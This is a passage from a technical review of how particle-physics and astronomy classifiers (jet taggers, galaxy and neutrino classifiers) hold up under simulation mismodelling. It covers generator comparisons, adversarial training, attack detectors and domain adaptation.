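With Sherpa included, the choice of test program still matters more than the choice of training program. *Deep learning in color* (2016) had already found that networks trained on Pythia and on Herwig performed similarly on Herwig jets. It also cites an ATLAS study in which taggers did better on real data than on Herwig jets but worse than on Pythia jets. In the 2025 ATLAS results, the tagger also rejected fewer real gluon jets at high momentum than Pythia predicts, although the difference is within the total uncertainty.

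Networks trained on Pythia and on Herwig have nearly equal AUCs on Sherpa jets, but the one trained on Pythia is overconfident. Among jets that it gives a particular probability of being quark jets, the true share of quark jets is lower than that probability. This would bias a result that uses the probabilities directly, as supernova cosmology does, but it would not matter to an analyst who sets a threshold and measures its efficiency.

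In *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging*, Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025) examined how swapping one simulation for another affects a physical result. They trained a large and a small network on Pythia jets, then used each to estimate the share of quark jets in mixed samples.

| True quark share | Network | Estimate, Pythia jets | Estimate, Herwig jets | Herwig jets, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
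| 50% | Large | 49.0% | 29.6% | 52.9% |
| 50% | Small | 50.4% | 33.6% | 47.8% |
| 25% | Large | 25.3% | 12.5% | 30.5% |
| 25% | Small | 25.8% | 15.7% | 26.8% |

To correct the estimates, the team trained more networks to distinguish Pythia jets from Herwig jets, then weighted one set of jets to resemble the other. They call the small network unbiased after this correction because its estimates are within two standard errors of the truth. But at a true share of 50%, the two networks have similar errors, 2.9 percentage points for the larger and 2.2 for the small one, and the small one meets this criterion mainly because its standard error is almost three times as large. Its advantage is clearer at 25%, where the larger network's error is 5.5 points and the small one's is 1.8.

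Without the correction, the estimated quark share fell. This is surprising because Butter and colleagues found that Herwig's gluon jets look more like quark jets, which should raise the estimate. Gambhir and colleagues do not explain the fall. Their correction would also be harder to use on real data, because a difference between real and simulated jets can come from a wrong mixture of quark and gluon jets as well as from wrong modelling.

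*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) investigated what causes the loss of performance. The researchers trained networks on Pythia and searched for a short formula that could do the same task. The formula performed about as well as the networks on Herwig jets. It also showed that the loss came largely from shifts in the input quantities, so physicists could see much of this problem in ordinary histograms if they had pure samples of real jets.

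B-jet taggers depend much less on the choice of program. GN2 accepts 1.6% fewer b-jets with Herwig's shower than in its training simulation, and 0.5% fewer with Sherpa. The changes are probably small because b-tagging relies on how far a long-lived hadron travels, which depends little on how the other hadrons form. GN2's acceptance of charm jets falls more, by 9.6% with Herwig and 6.2% with Sherpa. ATLAS concludes that GN2 depends no more on the simulation than its simpler predecessor does. That is fair overall, but the predecessor's charm acceptance fell by only 4.9% with Herwig.

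### Do better taggers have larger errors?

ATLAS's 2024 study of top-quark tagging combines generator swaps with known detector errors. The team trained six networks on about nine million simulated jets and tested them on 3.8 million. When set to keep half of the top-quark jets (a signal efficiency of 50%), the weakest network accepted one background jet in 18, and the strongest, ParticleNet, accepted one in 156. A baseline network given 15 quantities designed by physicists accepted one in 47.

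The team then altered the test jets by removing some tracks to represent uncertainty in track finding, shifting and smearing energies within the calorimeter's measured uncertainties, and replacing the models of the shower and of hadron formation. They took the resulting change in background rejection as the uncertainty. As noted earlier, better taggers had larger uncertainties, except for a network designed for images, which performed worst and also had a large uncertainty.

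For every tagger, errors in the simulated physics mattered more than errors in the detector. Attacks within measurement uncertainties do not cover these physics errors. ATLAS's detector variations are also incomplete, because they ignore cases where the calorimeter merges two particles or splits one.

The team checked the procedure on the baseline network, for which ATLAS could measure a scale factor. Between 350 and 1,000 GeV, the scale factor differed from one by less than the estimated uncertainty. This supports the method, but only for one of the simpler taggers and within the momentum range where real top-quark jets are available.

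ParticleNet may still be the better choice despite its larger uncertainty, because its background rejection would have to fall by 70% to match the baseline's in simulation. For a precise measurement, though, a smaller but better-known efficiency can be more useful. If ParticleNet rejected less background in real data than expected, a scale factor could correct the prediction but not restore the lost rejection.

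### Why two simulations are not enough

Physicists often use the difference between Pythia and Herwig as the uncertainty of a tagger. This assumes that nature is no farther from Pythia than Herwig is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tagger's efficiency depends on two poorly known features of jets, $a$ and $b$:

$$\varepsilon = 0.60 - 0.04\,a - 0.03\,b$$

Pythia has $a=b=0$, and Herwig has $a=1$ and $b=0$. Their efficiencies are 0.60 and 0.56, so the estimated uncertainty is 0.04. If the true values are $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, the true efficiency is 0.55, which is below both. If developers train the tagger to ignore $a$, Pythia and Herwig agree and the estimated uncertainty is zero, but the true efficiency is 0.57 and the error is 0.03.

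Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, found this effect in a network that identifies jets from W bosons. At a signal efficiency of 10%, its background rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig simulations. They then trained it against a second network, which was trained to distinguish Pythia from Herwig using the first network's score. The difference fell to about 20%, but the difference between Pythia and Sherpa stayed nearly the same. Physicists comparing only Pythia and Herwig would have believed that they had halved the uncertainty.

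A continuous range of simulations can have the same weakness. Ghosh and Nachman also trained a classifier to separate events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets. Calculations of such events contain an arbitrary scale, which physicists usually halve and double to estimate the effect of omitted terms. Training against this variation at least halved the variation's effect, but did not reduce the difference from a calculation that included the next terms.

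Adding Sherpa to the comparison helps, but three programs can still share a mistake. ATLAS mentions measurements of jet structure in which simulations and data disagreed by more than 50%, so the true value need not lie between the programs' predictions. For its quark–gluon tagger, ATLAS estimated the shower uncertainty from three programs for the 2015–2018 data, but from two versions of Herwig for the 2024 data. The estimate could therefore change between the two periods even if physicists' knowledge of jets did not.

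### Bright objects and simulated universes

In astronomy, objects with spectra serve as the sample of known composition. They tend to be bright, but surveys classify many faint objects, so a classifier trained and tested only on the bright ones can appear more accurate than it is.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 objects with spectra are bright and 50 are faint, and a classifier is right about 98% of the bright ones and 85% of the faint ones. Its measured accuracy is 97%. If 70% of the survey's objects are faint, its accuracy there is only 89%. Astronomers can correct the estimate by giving each object a weight equal to its group's share of the survey divided by its share of the spectroscopic sample:

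$$w_{\text{bright}} = \frac{0.30}{0.95} = 0.32, \qquad w_{\text{faint}} = \frac{0.70}{0.05} = 14$$

The weighted accuracy is 89%, as it should be, but it now depends heavily on 50 objects and has a statistical error of about 3.5 percentage points. The effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 1,000 to about 100.

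Weighting has the same limit as a scale factor. It assumes that, at a given brightness, objects with spectra resemble those without. If, among faint objects, astronomers mostly take spectra of those that already look like Type Ia supernovae, the faint sample with spectra will contain too few contaminants, and weighting by brightness will not correct this. Weighting also cannot represent objects so faint that none of them has a spectrum.

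Simulations can include such objects, and Vincenzi and colleagues tested their supernova classifier on several simulated versions of the Dark Energy Survey. The range of contamination they found reflects only the assumptions they varied, so it has the same limitation as a comparison of Pythia with Herwig.

Cosmologists can make a similar comparison with CAMELS, a public collection of simulated universes. It includes sets made with different programs, such as IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, which model gas, stars and black holes differently. A researcher can train a network on one set to estimate the density of matter, then test it on another. If the network's reported uncertainty is 0.02 but its average estimate shifts by 0.03, changing the program has caused a bias of 1.5 standard deviations.

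Comparing galaxy-merger classifiers across simulations also requires checking that both simulations use the same definition of a merger. If one counts mergers over the next 800 million years and the other over the next 500 million, some identical-looking galaxies will have different labels. The accuracy would then fall even if the images had the same distribution in both simulations. Training and testing on the second simulation alone would show how much of the loss comes from the task itself, as it does for quark and gluon jets.

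### How attacks compare with measured differences

The table compares changes in efficiency from measurements, generator swaps and attacks.

| Test | Efficiency | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Real data against simulation, earlier ATLAS taggers | b-jets | Typically less than 5% |
| Real data against simulation, ATLAS quark–gluon tagger | Forward quark jets | 5–6% lower |
| Change of simulation program, GN2 | b-jets | 0.5–1.6% lower |
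| Change of simulation program, GN2 | Charm jets | 6–10% lower |
| Attack within measurement errors (Flek, Jungs and colleagues) | Top-quark pairs | 3.3% lower |
| Attack within measurement errors (Flek, Jungs and colleagues) | Quark jets | 1.6% lower |
| Attack with small changes to histograms (Stein and colleagues) | b-jets | 18% lower |

Only large differences between the rows are meaningful, because the rows involve different taggers, and the attacks hold the background acceptance fixed while the GN2 comparison holds the threshold fixed. The effect of an attack limited by measurement errors is about as large as the differences physicists find in practice. For quark–gluon taggers it can be smaller, as the earlier comparison of AUCs showed.

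If real b-jets in top-quark events differed from simulation as much as in the attack by Stein and colleagues, ATLAS would easily notice when measuring the scale factor. An error of that size is therefore very unlikely for ordinary b-jets in those events, but the calibration gives no such assurance for jets of several thousand GeV or for the decays of an undiscovered particle.

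## Training on attacked examples and detecting them

Calibration corrects a tagger's efficiency only where physicists have suitable real jets. Developers can also try to make the tagger less sensitive to mismodelling by training it on attacked examples. Alternatively, they can leave the classifier unchanged and add a second network that detects and removes attacked events. Both methods work well against simulated attacks, but it is harder to show that they help with real data.

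### The training algorithm

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on simulated events. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attack has done its worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_i}\;J(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the shift applied to event $i$, which must stay within chosen limits. Finding the true maximum for every event would take far too long, so in practice training alternates between a quick attack and an ordinary update. Stein and colleagues trained their 184-input jet tagger this way:

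1. Take a batch of 65,536 simulated jets with their true classes.
2. Inner step: keep the weights fixed and attack the jets with the fast gradient sign method, shifting each input by 0.01 of its spread.
3. Outer step: keep the shifted inputs fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing a new attack against the updated network.

The tagger therefore never trains on the original jets, and the attack keeps up with the network as it changes.

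In a linear classifier, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers a signal event's score by $\varepsilon(|w_1|+\dots+|w_n|)$. Suppose an input averages $+d$ for signal and $-d$ for background. Giving it a weight $w$ raises the average signal score by $|w|d$, but lets the attack lower it by $|w|\varepsilon$. If $d$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attack removes more than the input adds, so training on attacked examples pushes the input's weight towards zero.

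A shift of 0.01 eliminates only very weak inputs. A tagger with 184 independent inputs, each with a spread of 1 and $d=0.01$, would reach an AUC of only 0.58. This may be why such training reduces accuracy on ordinary jets so little, although a deep network can respond in more complicated ways.

### Robustness without a large loss of accuracy

On unaltered jets, the ordinary and adversarially trained taggers both had an AUC of 0.946 for separating b-jets from light jets. For separating charm jets from light jets, their AUCs were 0.759 and 0.757, respectively. Stein and colleagues then attacked each tagger using its own gradients. Performance at separating charm jets from light jets fell by 21% for the ordinary tagger and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. If these are fractions of the AUC, the AUCs fell to about 0.60 and 0.69, which means the ordinary tagger lost about 60% of its advantage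 over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) and the adversarially trained one lost about a quarter.

The ordinary tagger had grown steadily more vulnerable with longer training, but the new tagger regained some robustness partway through, reaching a b–light AUC of about 0.938, and then lost a little.

Stein and colleagues attribute the improvement to a loss that is nearly constant around each jet, so that a small shift in any direction does little harm. They found indirect evidence for this in their test with a larger shift. The attack had moved the tracks of b-jets and light jets in opposite directions when the tagger was trained normally, but after adversarial training the shifts were roughly symmetric, as if their directions were random.

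In a 2023 follow-up to the work of Stein and colleagues, Stein mapped the loss surface around a randomly chosen jet. She varied the jet's transverse momentum and *pseudorapidity* (a measure of its angle to the beam) by up to half a standard deviation and calculated the loss at 250,000 points. The ordinary tagger's loss changed with both quantities. The adversarially trained tagger's loss was higher overall but flatter, and did not change with pseudorapidity.

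The scan covers only one jet and two inputs, neither of which does much to separate the flavours. It is still useful because it does not rely on gradients. Training against a single-step attack can give a network misleading gradients near the training examples, while the loss still rises steeply a little further away. This problem, called *gradient masking*, would also make an attack's shifts look random, but it would not produce a flat surface in a scan. Stein suggests scanning more inputs at once and adding a penalty to the training loss for the largest increase in loss found nearby.

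### DeepJet on real data

Stein (2022), in *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS*, extended the method to a version of DeepJet with 613 inputs and tested it on recorded collisions. The training again used a shift of 0.01, scaled to each input's distribution, and left whole numbers and empty slots unchanged. The test attack used the same shift size and could not change any input by more than 20%. The table gives the AUCs in simulation.

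| Task | Jets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| b against light | Unaltered | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| b against light | Attacked | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Charm against b | Unaltered | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| Charm against b | Attacked | 0.722 | 0.817 |
| Charm against light | Unaltered | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Charm against light | Attacked | 0.577 | 0.649 |

Here robustness came with a small but visible loss in performance. DeepJet was also more vulnerable than the 184-input tagger to begin with. The attack lowered DeepJet's b–light AUC by 0.077, while a shift five times larger had lowered the other tagger's by 0.063. Stein attributes DeepJet's greater vulnerability to its several hundred extra inputs.

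For the test on real data, CMS selected three samples of jets recorded in 2017. Events with a Z boson that decays to two muons supply mostly light jets. Events with a W boson and a jet that contains a muon are richer in charm jets, and similar events with additional jets are richer in b-jets. Stein compared the taggers' scores in data and simulation before any calibration, without attacking either. She measured the disagreement with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the square of the distance $D_{JS}$ used in CONSERVAttack. Lower values mean better agreement.

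| Sample enriched in | Score | Ordinary training (× 0.001) | Adversarial training (× 0.001) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light jets | b against light | 0.36 | 0.06 | −82% |
| Light jets | Charm against b | 0.35 | 0.06 | −84% |
| Light jets | Charm against light | 0.95 | 0.47 | −51% |
| Charm jets | b against light | 2.63 | 1.89 | −28% |
| Charm jets | Charm against b | 2.35 | 3.07 | +31% |
| Charm jets | Charm against light | 2.26 | 1.77 | −22% |
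| b-jets | b against light | 3.51 | 3.33 | −5% |
| b-jets | Charm against b | 2.53 | 3.01 | +19% |
| b-jets | Charm against light | 4.82 | 2.92 | −39% |

Agreement improved in seven of nine comparisons. That count is weak evidence by itself, because nine coin tosses produce at least seven heads 9% of the time, and these comparisons are not independent. The 65% fall in average divergence for light jets is more convincing. The average divergence fell by only 7% in the charm sample and 15% in the b-jet sample. Improvement is useful for light jets because their scale factors tend to be furthest from one and are difficult to measure.

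The divergences have no stated uncertainties, and some divergence always comes from chance. With 30 bins and 100,000 jets in each sample, for instance, chance alone would produce about 0.07 on the table's scale, so there might be little room to improve on the lowest values. The table also compares only one tagger of each kind, and retraining with different starting weights could change the numbers.

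Good agreement with data is also not enough to make a good tagger, since one that gave every jet the same score would agree perfectly but be useless. The new DeepJet is slightly less accurate in simulation, so part of its better agreement could come from using less information. A helpful control would be an ordinary DeepJet whose training stops early, at the same AUC of 0.960. If its agreement with data improved just as much, the attacks would not be necessary.

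In the charm sample, real charm jets received high charm scores less often than simulated ones after ordinary training. After adversarial training, they passed a cut on the charm-against-b score more often than simulated ones, and the divergence between data and simulation grew. Stein regards the higher pass rate as a sign that the tagger generalises well to data. Physicists would still have to correct for the disagreement, with a scale factor above one instead of below.

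Stein concludes that a shift of 0.01 was almost ideal for light jets but close to an over-correction for charm jets, and suggests choosing a separate shift size for each flavour. Physicists would then need to choose the sizes on one part of the data and check the agreement on another, because otherwise the agreement would partly reflect the tuning.

### Taggers in use in 2026

The CMS Collaboration's *Adversarial training* (2022), the official note on the DeepJet study, envisaged adversarial training for the taggers of Run 3, the LHC data-taking period that began that year. CMS later trained several taggers this way, including RobustParT and its successor, UParT. RobustParT is a transformer, a type of network that compares every particle in a jet with every other. UParT also identifies strange-quark jets and tau leptons and estimates jet energies.

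UParT uses a different attack from DeepJet, one that accounts for the size of each gradient as well as its direction (Sarkar, *UParT*, 2024). Stein proposed a similar change in 2023.

The CMS Collaboration's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares these taggers on simulated top-quark pairs. The table gives their b-jet efficiencies at three thresholds, each defined by the fraction of charm and light jets that pass.

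| Tagger | Adversarial training | 1% pass | 0.1% pass | 0.01% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | No | 82.8% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| RobustParT | Yes | 81.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| ParticleNet | No | 85.8% | 70.6% | 51.2% |
| UParT, first version | Yes | 85.4% | 71.8% | 56.5% |
| UParT, second version | Yes | 85.9% | 73.4% | 59.6% |

RobustParT was less efficient than ParticleNet except at the strictest threshold. UParT roughly matched ParticleNet at the loosest threshold shown and did better at the other two. Adversarially trained networks can evidently perform well, but the table does not show how much adversarial training lowers performance, because the networks also differ in design and training data. For example, the second version of UParT has almost three times as many parameters as the first and was trained on twice as many jets.

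Sarkar also reports that, in both proton and lead collisions, UParT withstands the attack it was trained on much better than the same kind of network with ordinary training. De Moor (2024) calls the training method data-agnostic in *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, the thesis that introduced UParT. The method needs no recorded jets, but it also has no information about which faults the simulation has.

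*Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (Seidel, 2026) lists UParT, which uses adversarial training, and ParticleNet, which does not, among the taggers that CMS has commissioned with Run 3 data. Both are therefore available for analyses. Commissioning shows that a tagger works on real jets, but it does not measure how much adversarial training contributed. None of these UParT results compares the same network's performance on real data with and without adversarial training, so the DeepJet study is more direct evidence of a benefit.

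### Retraining against CONSERVAttack

Bechtle and colleagues tried adversarial training on their 30-input Higgs network. They attacked the training events with CONSERVAttack, added the altered events to the originals and trained again. They did this ten times with different attack settings, keeping all earlier attacked events in the training set. The attacks always targeted the original network, whereas Stein and colleagues computed new attacks as their tagger changed.

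For the test, they trained ten copies of the original network with different starting weights and attacked each copy. These attacks fooled the original networks about 70% of the time, even though most had targeted a different copy. After adversarial training, the fooling ratio fell to about 20% on average over the ten rounds. Choosing the best round for each network gave about 15%, but this figure is probably optimistic because they used the same test attacks to choose the round.

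The retrained networks faced attacks generated from other copies of the network, not from their own gradients. Bechtle and colleagues first used attacks with full access to the network, but found it very hard to build networks that withstand them. They argue that attacks from other copies are more realistic, since a fault in a simulation does not depend on the network that will classify the simulated events.

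That argument is reasonable, but the new network may withstand shifts that fooled an old one and still be fooled by others of the same size. A fooling ratio of 0.15 on old attacks is therefore not an upper limit on the new network's error.

A convincing test would begin with a new attack on the final network, using many steps and several starting points. It would then include changes that were not part of the training. Stein tested the 184-input tagger this way with random noise, with all inputs shifted up or down together, and with attacks computed on another network. The adversarially trained tagger was more robust in every case. Missing tracks and a change of simulation program would be harder tests, because neither is a small shift of existing inputs. In the 2023 follow-up, Stein acknowledges the view that adversarial methods can hardly deal with differences between simulation programs.

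### Mixing ordinary and attacked events

Flek and colleagues retrained their three networks on a mixture of ordinary events and events altered by attacks that stayed within measurement uncertainties. The table gives signal efficiencies at a fixed background rejection, with statistical errors of 0.002–0.005.

| Task | Training events | Efficiency, ordinary events | Efficiency, attacked events |
|---|---|---|---|
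| Top-quark pairs against W pairs | Ordinary | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| Top-quark pairs against W pairs | Mixed | 0.603 | 0.614 |
| Quark jets against gluon jets | Ordinary | 0.794 | 0.781 |
| Quark jets against gluon jets | Mixed | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| Missing transverse energy above 60 GeV | Ordinary | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| Missing transverse energy above 60 GeV | Mixed | 0.480 | 0.488 |

Training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked events removed most of the attack's effect. When Flek and colleagues trained only on attacked events, efficiency on ordinary events fell in all three tasks, to 0.580, 0.779 and 0.479. The mixture did not prevent this loss in the third task.

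In the first and third tasks, the mixed networks did slightly better on attacked events than on ordinary ones, by 0.010 ± 0.006 and 0.008 ± 0.004. These differences could be due to chance or to *label leaking*. The attack uses each event's true class to decide which way to shift it, so the shift contains a clue to the class. A network that learns this clue will seem robust without being so. Stein and colleagues looked for signs of label leaking in their tagger and found none.

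A new attack on the mixed networks could help settle the question, because a clue they learned from the original attack might then point to the wrong class. Flek and colleagues instead tested the mixed networks on events attacked with the original network's gradients.

The quark–gluon network's AUC on ordinary jets also rose, from 0.704 to 0.716. The network had only about 40,000 training jets, and attacked copies may help when data are scarce. Bechtle and colleagues tested this by cutting the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000. Adding attacked copies raised the AUC on unaltered events in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. They warn that attacked events can make a network less accurate when training data are plentiful. Comparing the attacked copies with randomly shifted ones would show whether the gain depends on the attack or only on more varied examples.

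### A separate network to recognise attacks

Bechtle and colleagues also trained a *detector*, a second network that takes the same inputs as the classifier and learns to distinguish attacked events from unaltered ones. Physicists would discard any event the detector flags and classify the rest as usual.

If $F$ is the original fooling ratio and the detector finds a fraction $d$ of the successful attacks, the corrected ratio is

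$$F_{\text{corrected}} = F\,(1-d)$$

On the Higgs task, the detectors reduced the ratio from about 0.70 to between 0.05 and 0.08, which means they found roughly nine in ten successful attacks. They were tested on attacks against other copies of the classifier, but none of these attacks was designed to avoid detection. A stronger test would be to search for shifts that fool both the classifier and the detector.

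The formula does not count unaltered events that the detector flags by mistake, so a detector that flagged everything would have a corrected fooling ratio of zero. In the earlier ring example, the detector found 57% of the attacked events and lowered the ratio from 0.354 to 0.153, but it also flagged 21% of the unaltered events. Many of the attacked background events had nearly the same coordinates as genuine signal, so no detector could remove them without also removing signal.

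With 30 inputs, the detector may recognise unusual combinations of values that do not show up in the usual checks. Bechtle and colleagues tested this with a version of their attack that preserves distance correlation. Detectors for these attacks performed almost as well as detectors for attacks that preserved only linear correlations, although both had few training examples and performed worse than the main detector.

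The detector that Flek and colleagues trained did no better than guessing on small shifts. Detectors can therefore remove some of the large, implausible changes that CONSERVAttack allows, but not the small ones that a real instrument is more likely to produce.

### The detector on real CMS events

Bechtle and colleagues trained the detectors for their top-quark and W-pair task only on simulation, then applied them to real events that CMS recorded in 2012. If real events differed from simulation in the same way as attacked events do, the detectors should have flagged more of them.

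About 80% of events passed even with a strict threshold, and the average was nearly the same for real and simulated events. The results for real events varied more from one detector to another. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that attack-like differences are unlikely to be the only reason classifiers perform worse on real data than on simulation.

A small number of attack-like events could still go unnoticed. If, for example, 80% of ordinary events and 10% of attacked ones pass, and 2% of the real events resembled attacked ones, the pass rate would fall only from 80% to 78.6%. CMS selected the real events because they contained a muon, which many processes produce, whereas the simulated events were top-quark or W pairs. This difference in composition could also hide a difference in modelling. A detector trained on CONSERVAttack may not flag other faults, such as a wrong number of particles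 in gluon jets.

### What discarding genuine events costs

Losing genuine events increases the statistical error. In the earlier counting example, the analysis expected 6,000 signal and 2,480 background events to pass. If a detector keeps 80% of both, the statistical error on the measured rate rises from 1.5% to 1.7%.

An error in the detector's pass rate can do more damage. If the simulation predicts 80% and the true figure is 78%, physicists will measure a rate that is 3.5% too low. In the same example, the attack within measurement uncertainties caused an error of 3.3%. The detector could therefore introduce an error about as large as the one caused by the attack, unless physicists measured its pass rate in real data as they do for the tagger.

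A detector may reject some kinds of genuine event more often than others, which its average pass rate does not show. Bechtle and colleagues checked for this with ten detectors. Significantly more genuine events were flagged by two, three or four detectors than would be expected if every genuine event were equally likely to be flagged.

They infer that some genuine events systematically look like attacked ones. A more ordinary explanation is that some events are harder to classify, as in any classification task. If half the events had a 2% chance of a flag and half had an 18% chance, four flags would be three times as common as if every event had a 10% chance. Under either explanation, the detector removes particular kinds of event. If these are more common at certain jet masses, the cut could create a false peak, so physicists should also measure the detector's pass rate in each mass interval.

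In a search, the detector might also reject the events physicists most want to find. It is trained on examples of known processes, so it could flag the decay of an unknown particle merely because the combination of measurements is unfamiliar. Physicists can avoid this by keeping flagged events in the analysis and using the detector only to compare how often it flags real and simulated events in control regions.

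## Aligning two datasets and building limits into the network

Unlike adversarial training, domain adaptation uses real data. Developers train a network on labelled simulated events and unlabelled real events together, and penalise it for representing the two differently. Without a second dataset, they can also choose a network design that cannot respond strongly to certain small changes in the input, whatever it learns in training.

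### Maximum mean discrepancy

A deep classifier first turns each event into a list of numbers, called the event's *representation*, and the last layers compute the class scores from that list. The networks in *DeepAdversaries*, for example, represent each galaxy image by 256 numbers. If the last layers were trained only on simulated events, they may be unreliable for real events whose representations differ from the simulated ones. One kind of domain adaptation therefore adds to the loss a term that grows with the distance between the two sets of representations.

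Ćiprijanović and colleagues measured this distance with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. If $z$ and $z'$ are the representations of two random events from the first dataset, and $z^*$ and $z^{*\prime}$ those of two random events from the second, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z^*,z^{*\prime})] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,z^*)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many such pairs. The *kernel* $k$ measures how similar two events are. A common choice is $\exp(-\lVert z-z^*\rVert^2/2\epsilon^2)$, which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for representations much farther apart than the width $\epsilon$. The first two terms give the average similarity within each dataset, and the last gives the similarity between them. If the representations have the same distribution in both datasets, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

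The result depends on the kernel width $\epsilon$. Suppose that $\epsilon=1$ and that every event has the representation 0 in the first dataset and 1 in the second. The squared MMD is then $1+1-2e^{-0.5}=0.79$. It would be 1.98 if the second dataset were at 3, and 2.00 if it were at 4. Moving the second dataset from 4 to 3 hardly lowers the penalty, so the gradient there is nearly zero and does little to bring the datasets together. A width of 10 would avoid this, but the penalty for a distance of 1 would then be only 0.01. Ćiprijanović and colleagues combined kernels of several widths.

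The training loss was the ordinary classification loss plus 0.05 times the MMD term. The network received class labels only for images with ten years of exposure, and the noisier one-year images contributed only to the MMD term.

| Network | Images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ten-year noise | 72% | 82% |
| ResNet18 | One-year noise | 43% | 66% |
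| ConvNet | Ten-year noise | 70% | 69% |
| ConvNet | One-year noise | 48% | 57% |

ResNet18 also improved on the ten-year images, where there was no difference in noise to correct. Ćiprijanović and colleagues attribute this to domain adaptation, which kept the network from overfitting and let it train longer. Some of ResNet18's 23-point gain on noisy images may have the same cause. ConvNet gained nothing on the ten-year images, so its nine-point gain on noisy images is clearer evidence that alignment helps.

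One-pixel attacks still changed the class of 136 of 150 galaxies after adaptation. This is not surprising, because the network had aligned clean images with noisy ones and had seen no images with a single faulty pixel. The attacks did need more rounds of searching, and they moved ResNet18's representations 2.3 times as far on average as before. That increase is hard to interpret, because doubling every number in a network's representations and halving the weights applied to them would double all distances without changing any decision. The average distance between clean and noisy images of the same galaxy also grew, by a factor of 1.5, so part of the increase may be a change of scale.

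### Optimal transport and recent surveys

Pandya and colleagues developed SIDDA in 2025 partly because MMD needs so much tuning. They also note that MMD can be biased for small samples and often fails to align representations with many dimensions. SIDDA instead uses the *Sinkhorn divergence*, which starts from the least total movement needed to bring one set of points onto the other. In the example above, the second group must move 4 units per event to get from 4 to 0, but only 3 units from 3, so the penalty keeps falling as the groups approach each other.

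Computing the exact cost is slow, so the method adds a smoothing term of strength $\sigma$. The smoothed cost $OT_\sigma$ is not zero even between a dataset and itself, and the Sinkhorn divergence subtracts this offset:

$$S_\sigma(\mu,\nu) = OT_\sigma(\mu,\nu) - \tfrac12 OT_\sigma(\mu,\mu) - \tfrac12 OT_\sigma(\nu,\nu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of the two sets of representations. SIDDA adjusts $\sigma$ during training, along with the relative weights of the classification and alignment losses. It raised accuracy by up to about 40% on unlabelled images and by at most about 1% on labelled ones. In the best cases, it also reduced the error in the network's predicted probabilities by more than a factor of ten.

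Astronomers now use domain adaptation between real surveys as well as between simulations and observations. In *From DES to KiDS*, Thuruthipilly, Lisiecki and colleagues (2026) use it to detect faint, diffuse galaxies in a second survey. *J-PAS* transfers a classifier from simulated to observed objects with semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled data.

### A competing network that identifies the dataset

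Particle physicists more often measure the difference with a second network, which reads the representation and predicts whether an event came from simulation or real data. Both networks train at the same time. The dataset network adjusts its own weights to improve its prediction, while the layers that produce the representation change in the opposite direction. For a weight $w$ in those shared layers, the combined gradient is

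$$G = k_1\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial w} - k_2\frac{\partial L_{\text{dataset}}}{\partial w}$$

The first term improves particle classification, and the minus sign in front of the second makes the datasets harder to distinguish. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set the relative weight of the two terms. Developers call this technique *gradient reversal*.

*Adversarial methods to reduce simulation bias in neutrino interaction event filtering* (Babicz, Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues, 2022) tested it on simulations of ICARUS, a 760-ton liquid-argon detector at Fermilab. ICARUS sits close to the surface, where cosmic rays outnumber neutrinos by more than three to one even during the brief pulses of the neutrino beam. Charged particles in the argon produce flashes of light, which 360 sensors record. An ordinary network used the time and duration of these flashes to keep 98.9% of simulated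 neutrinos and reject 76.3% of cosmic rays.

The team then made mock data by adding random noise to the sensors. With a 10% chance of noise in each sensor, the ordinary network kept only 66.4% of neutrinos and rejected 79.0% of cosmic rays. After domain adaptation, which used no class labels for the mock data, the network kept 88.8% of neutrinos and rejected 71.0% of cosmic rays.

Some of this 22-point gain came from accepting more events of both kinds, neutrinos and cosmic rays. The next table removes that effect by adjusting each threshold so that the network rejects 75% of cosmic rays. It gives the percentage of neutrinos kept.

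| Chance of noise per sensor | Ordinary network | Adapted, no labels | Adapted, half of mock cosmic rays labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.3–99.0 | 98.7–98.9 |
| 2% | 91.5 | 93.6 | 89.6 |
| 5% | 81.7 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| 10% | 74.7 | 86.0 | 88.6 |

Adaptation without labels recovered nearly half of the lost efficiency at the highest noise level but made little difference at the 2% level, where adding labels lowered the efficiency. Real labels of this kind would be easy to obtain, because any event the detector records while the beam is off must come from cosmic rays.

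All of these data were simulated. About 71% of the simulated events and 81% of the mock events contained neutrinos, whereas cosmic rays dominate the real sample. The test therefore did not show how the method performs when class proportions differ greatly between datasets.

### Tau leptons in real collisions

CMS has used gradient reversal in a tagger for physics analyses. *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes version 2.5 of DeepTau, which distinguishes tau leptons that decay to hadrons from jets, electrons and muons. The simulation was least accurate at high scores, where the sample is purest and most useful. CMS could not drop the mismodelled inputs because they also carry useful information and because the mismodelling involved combinations of many inputs.

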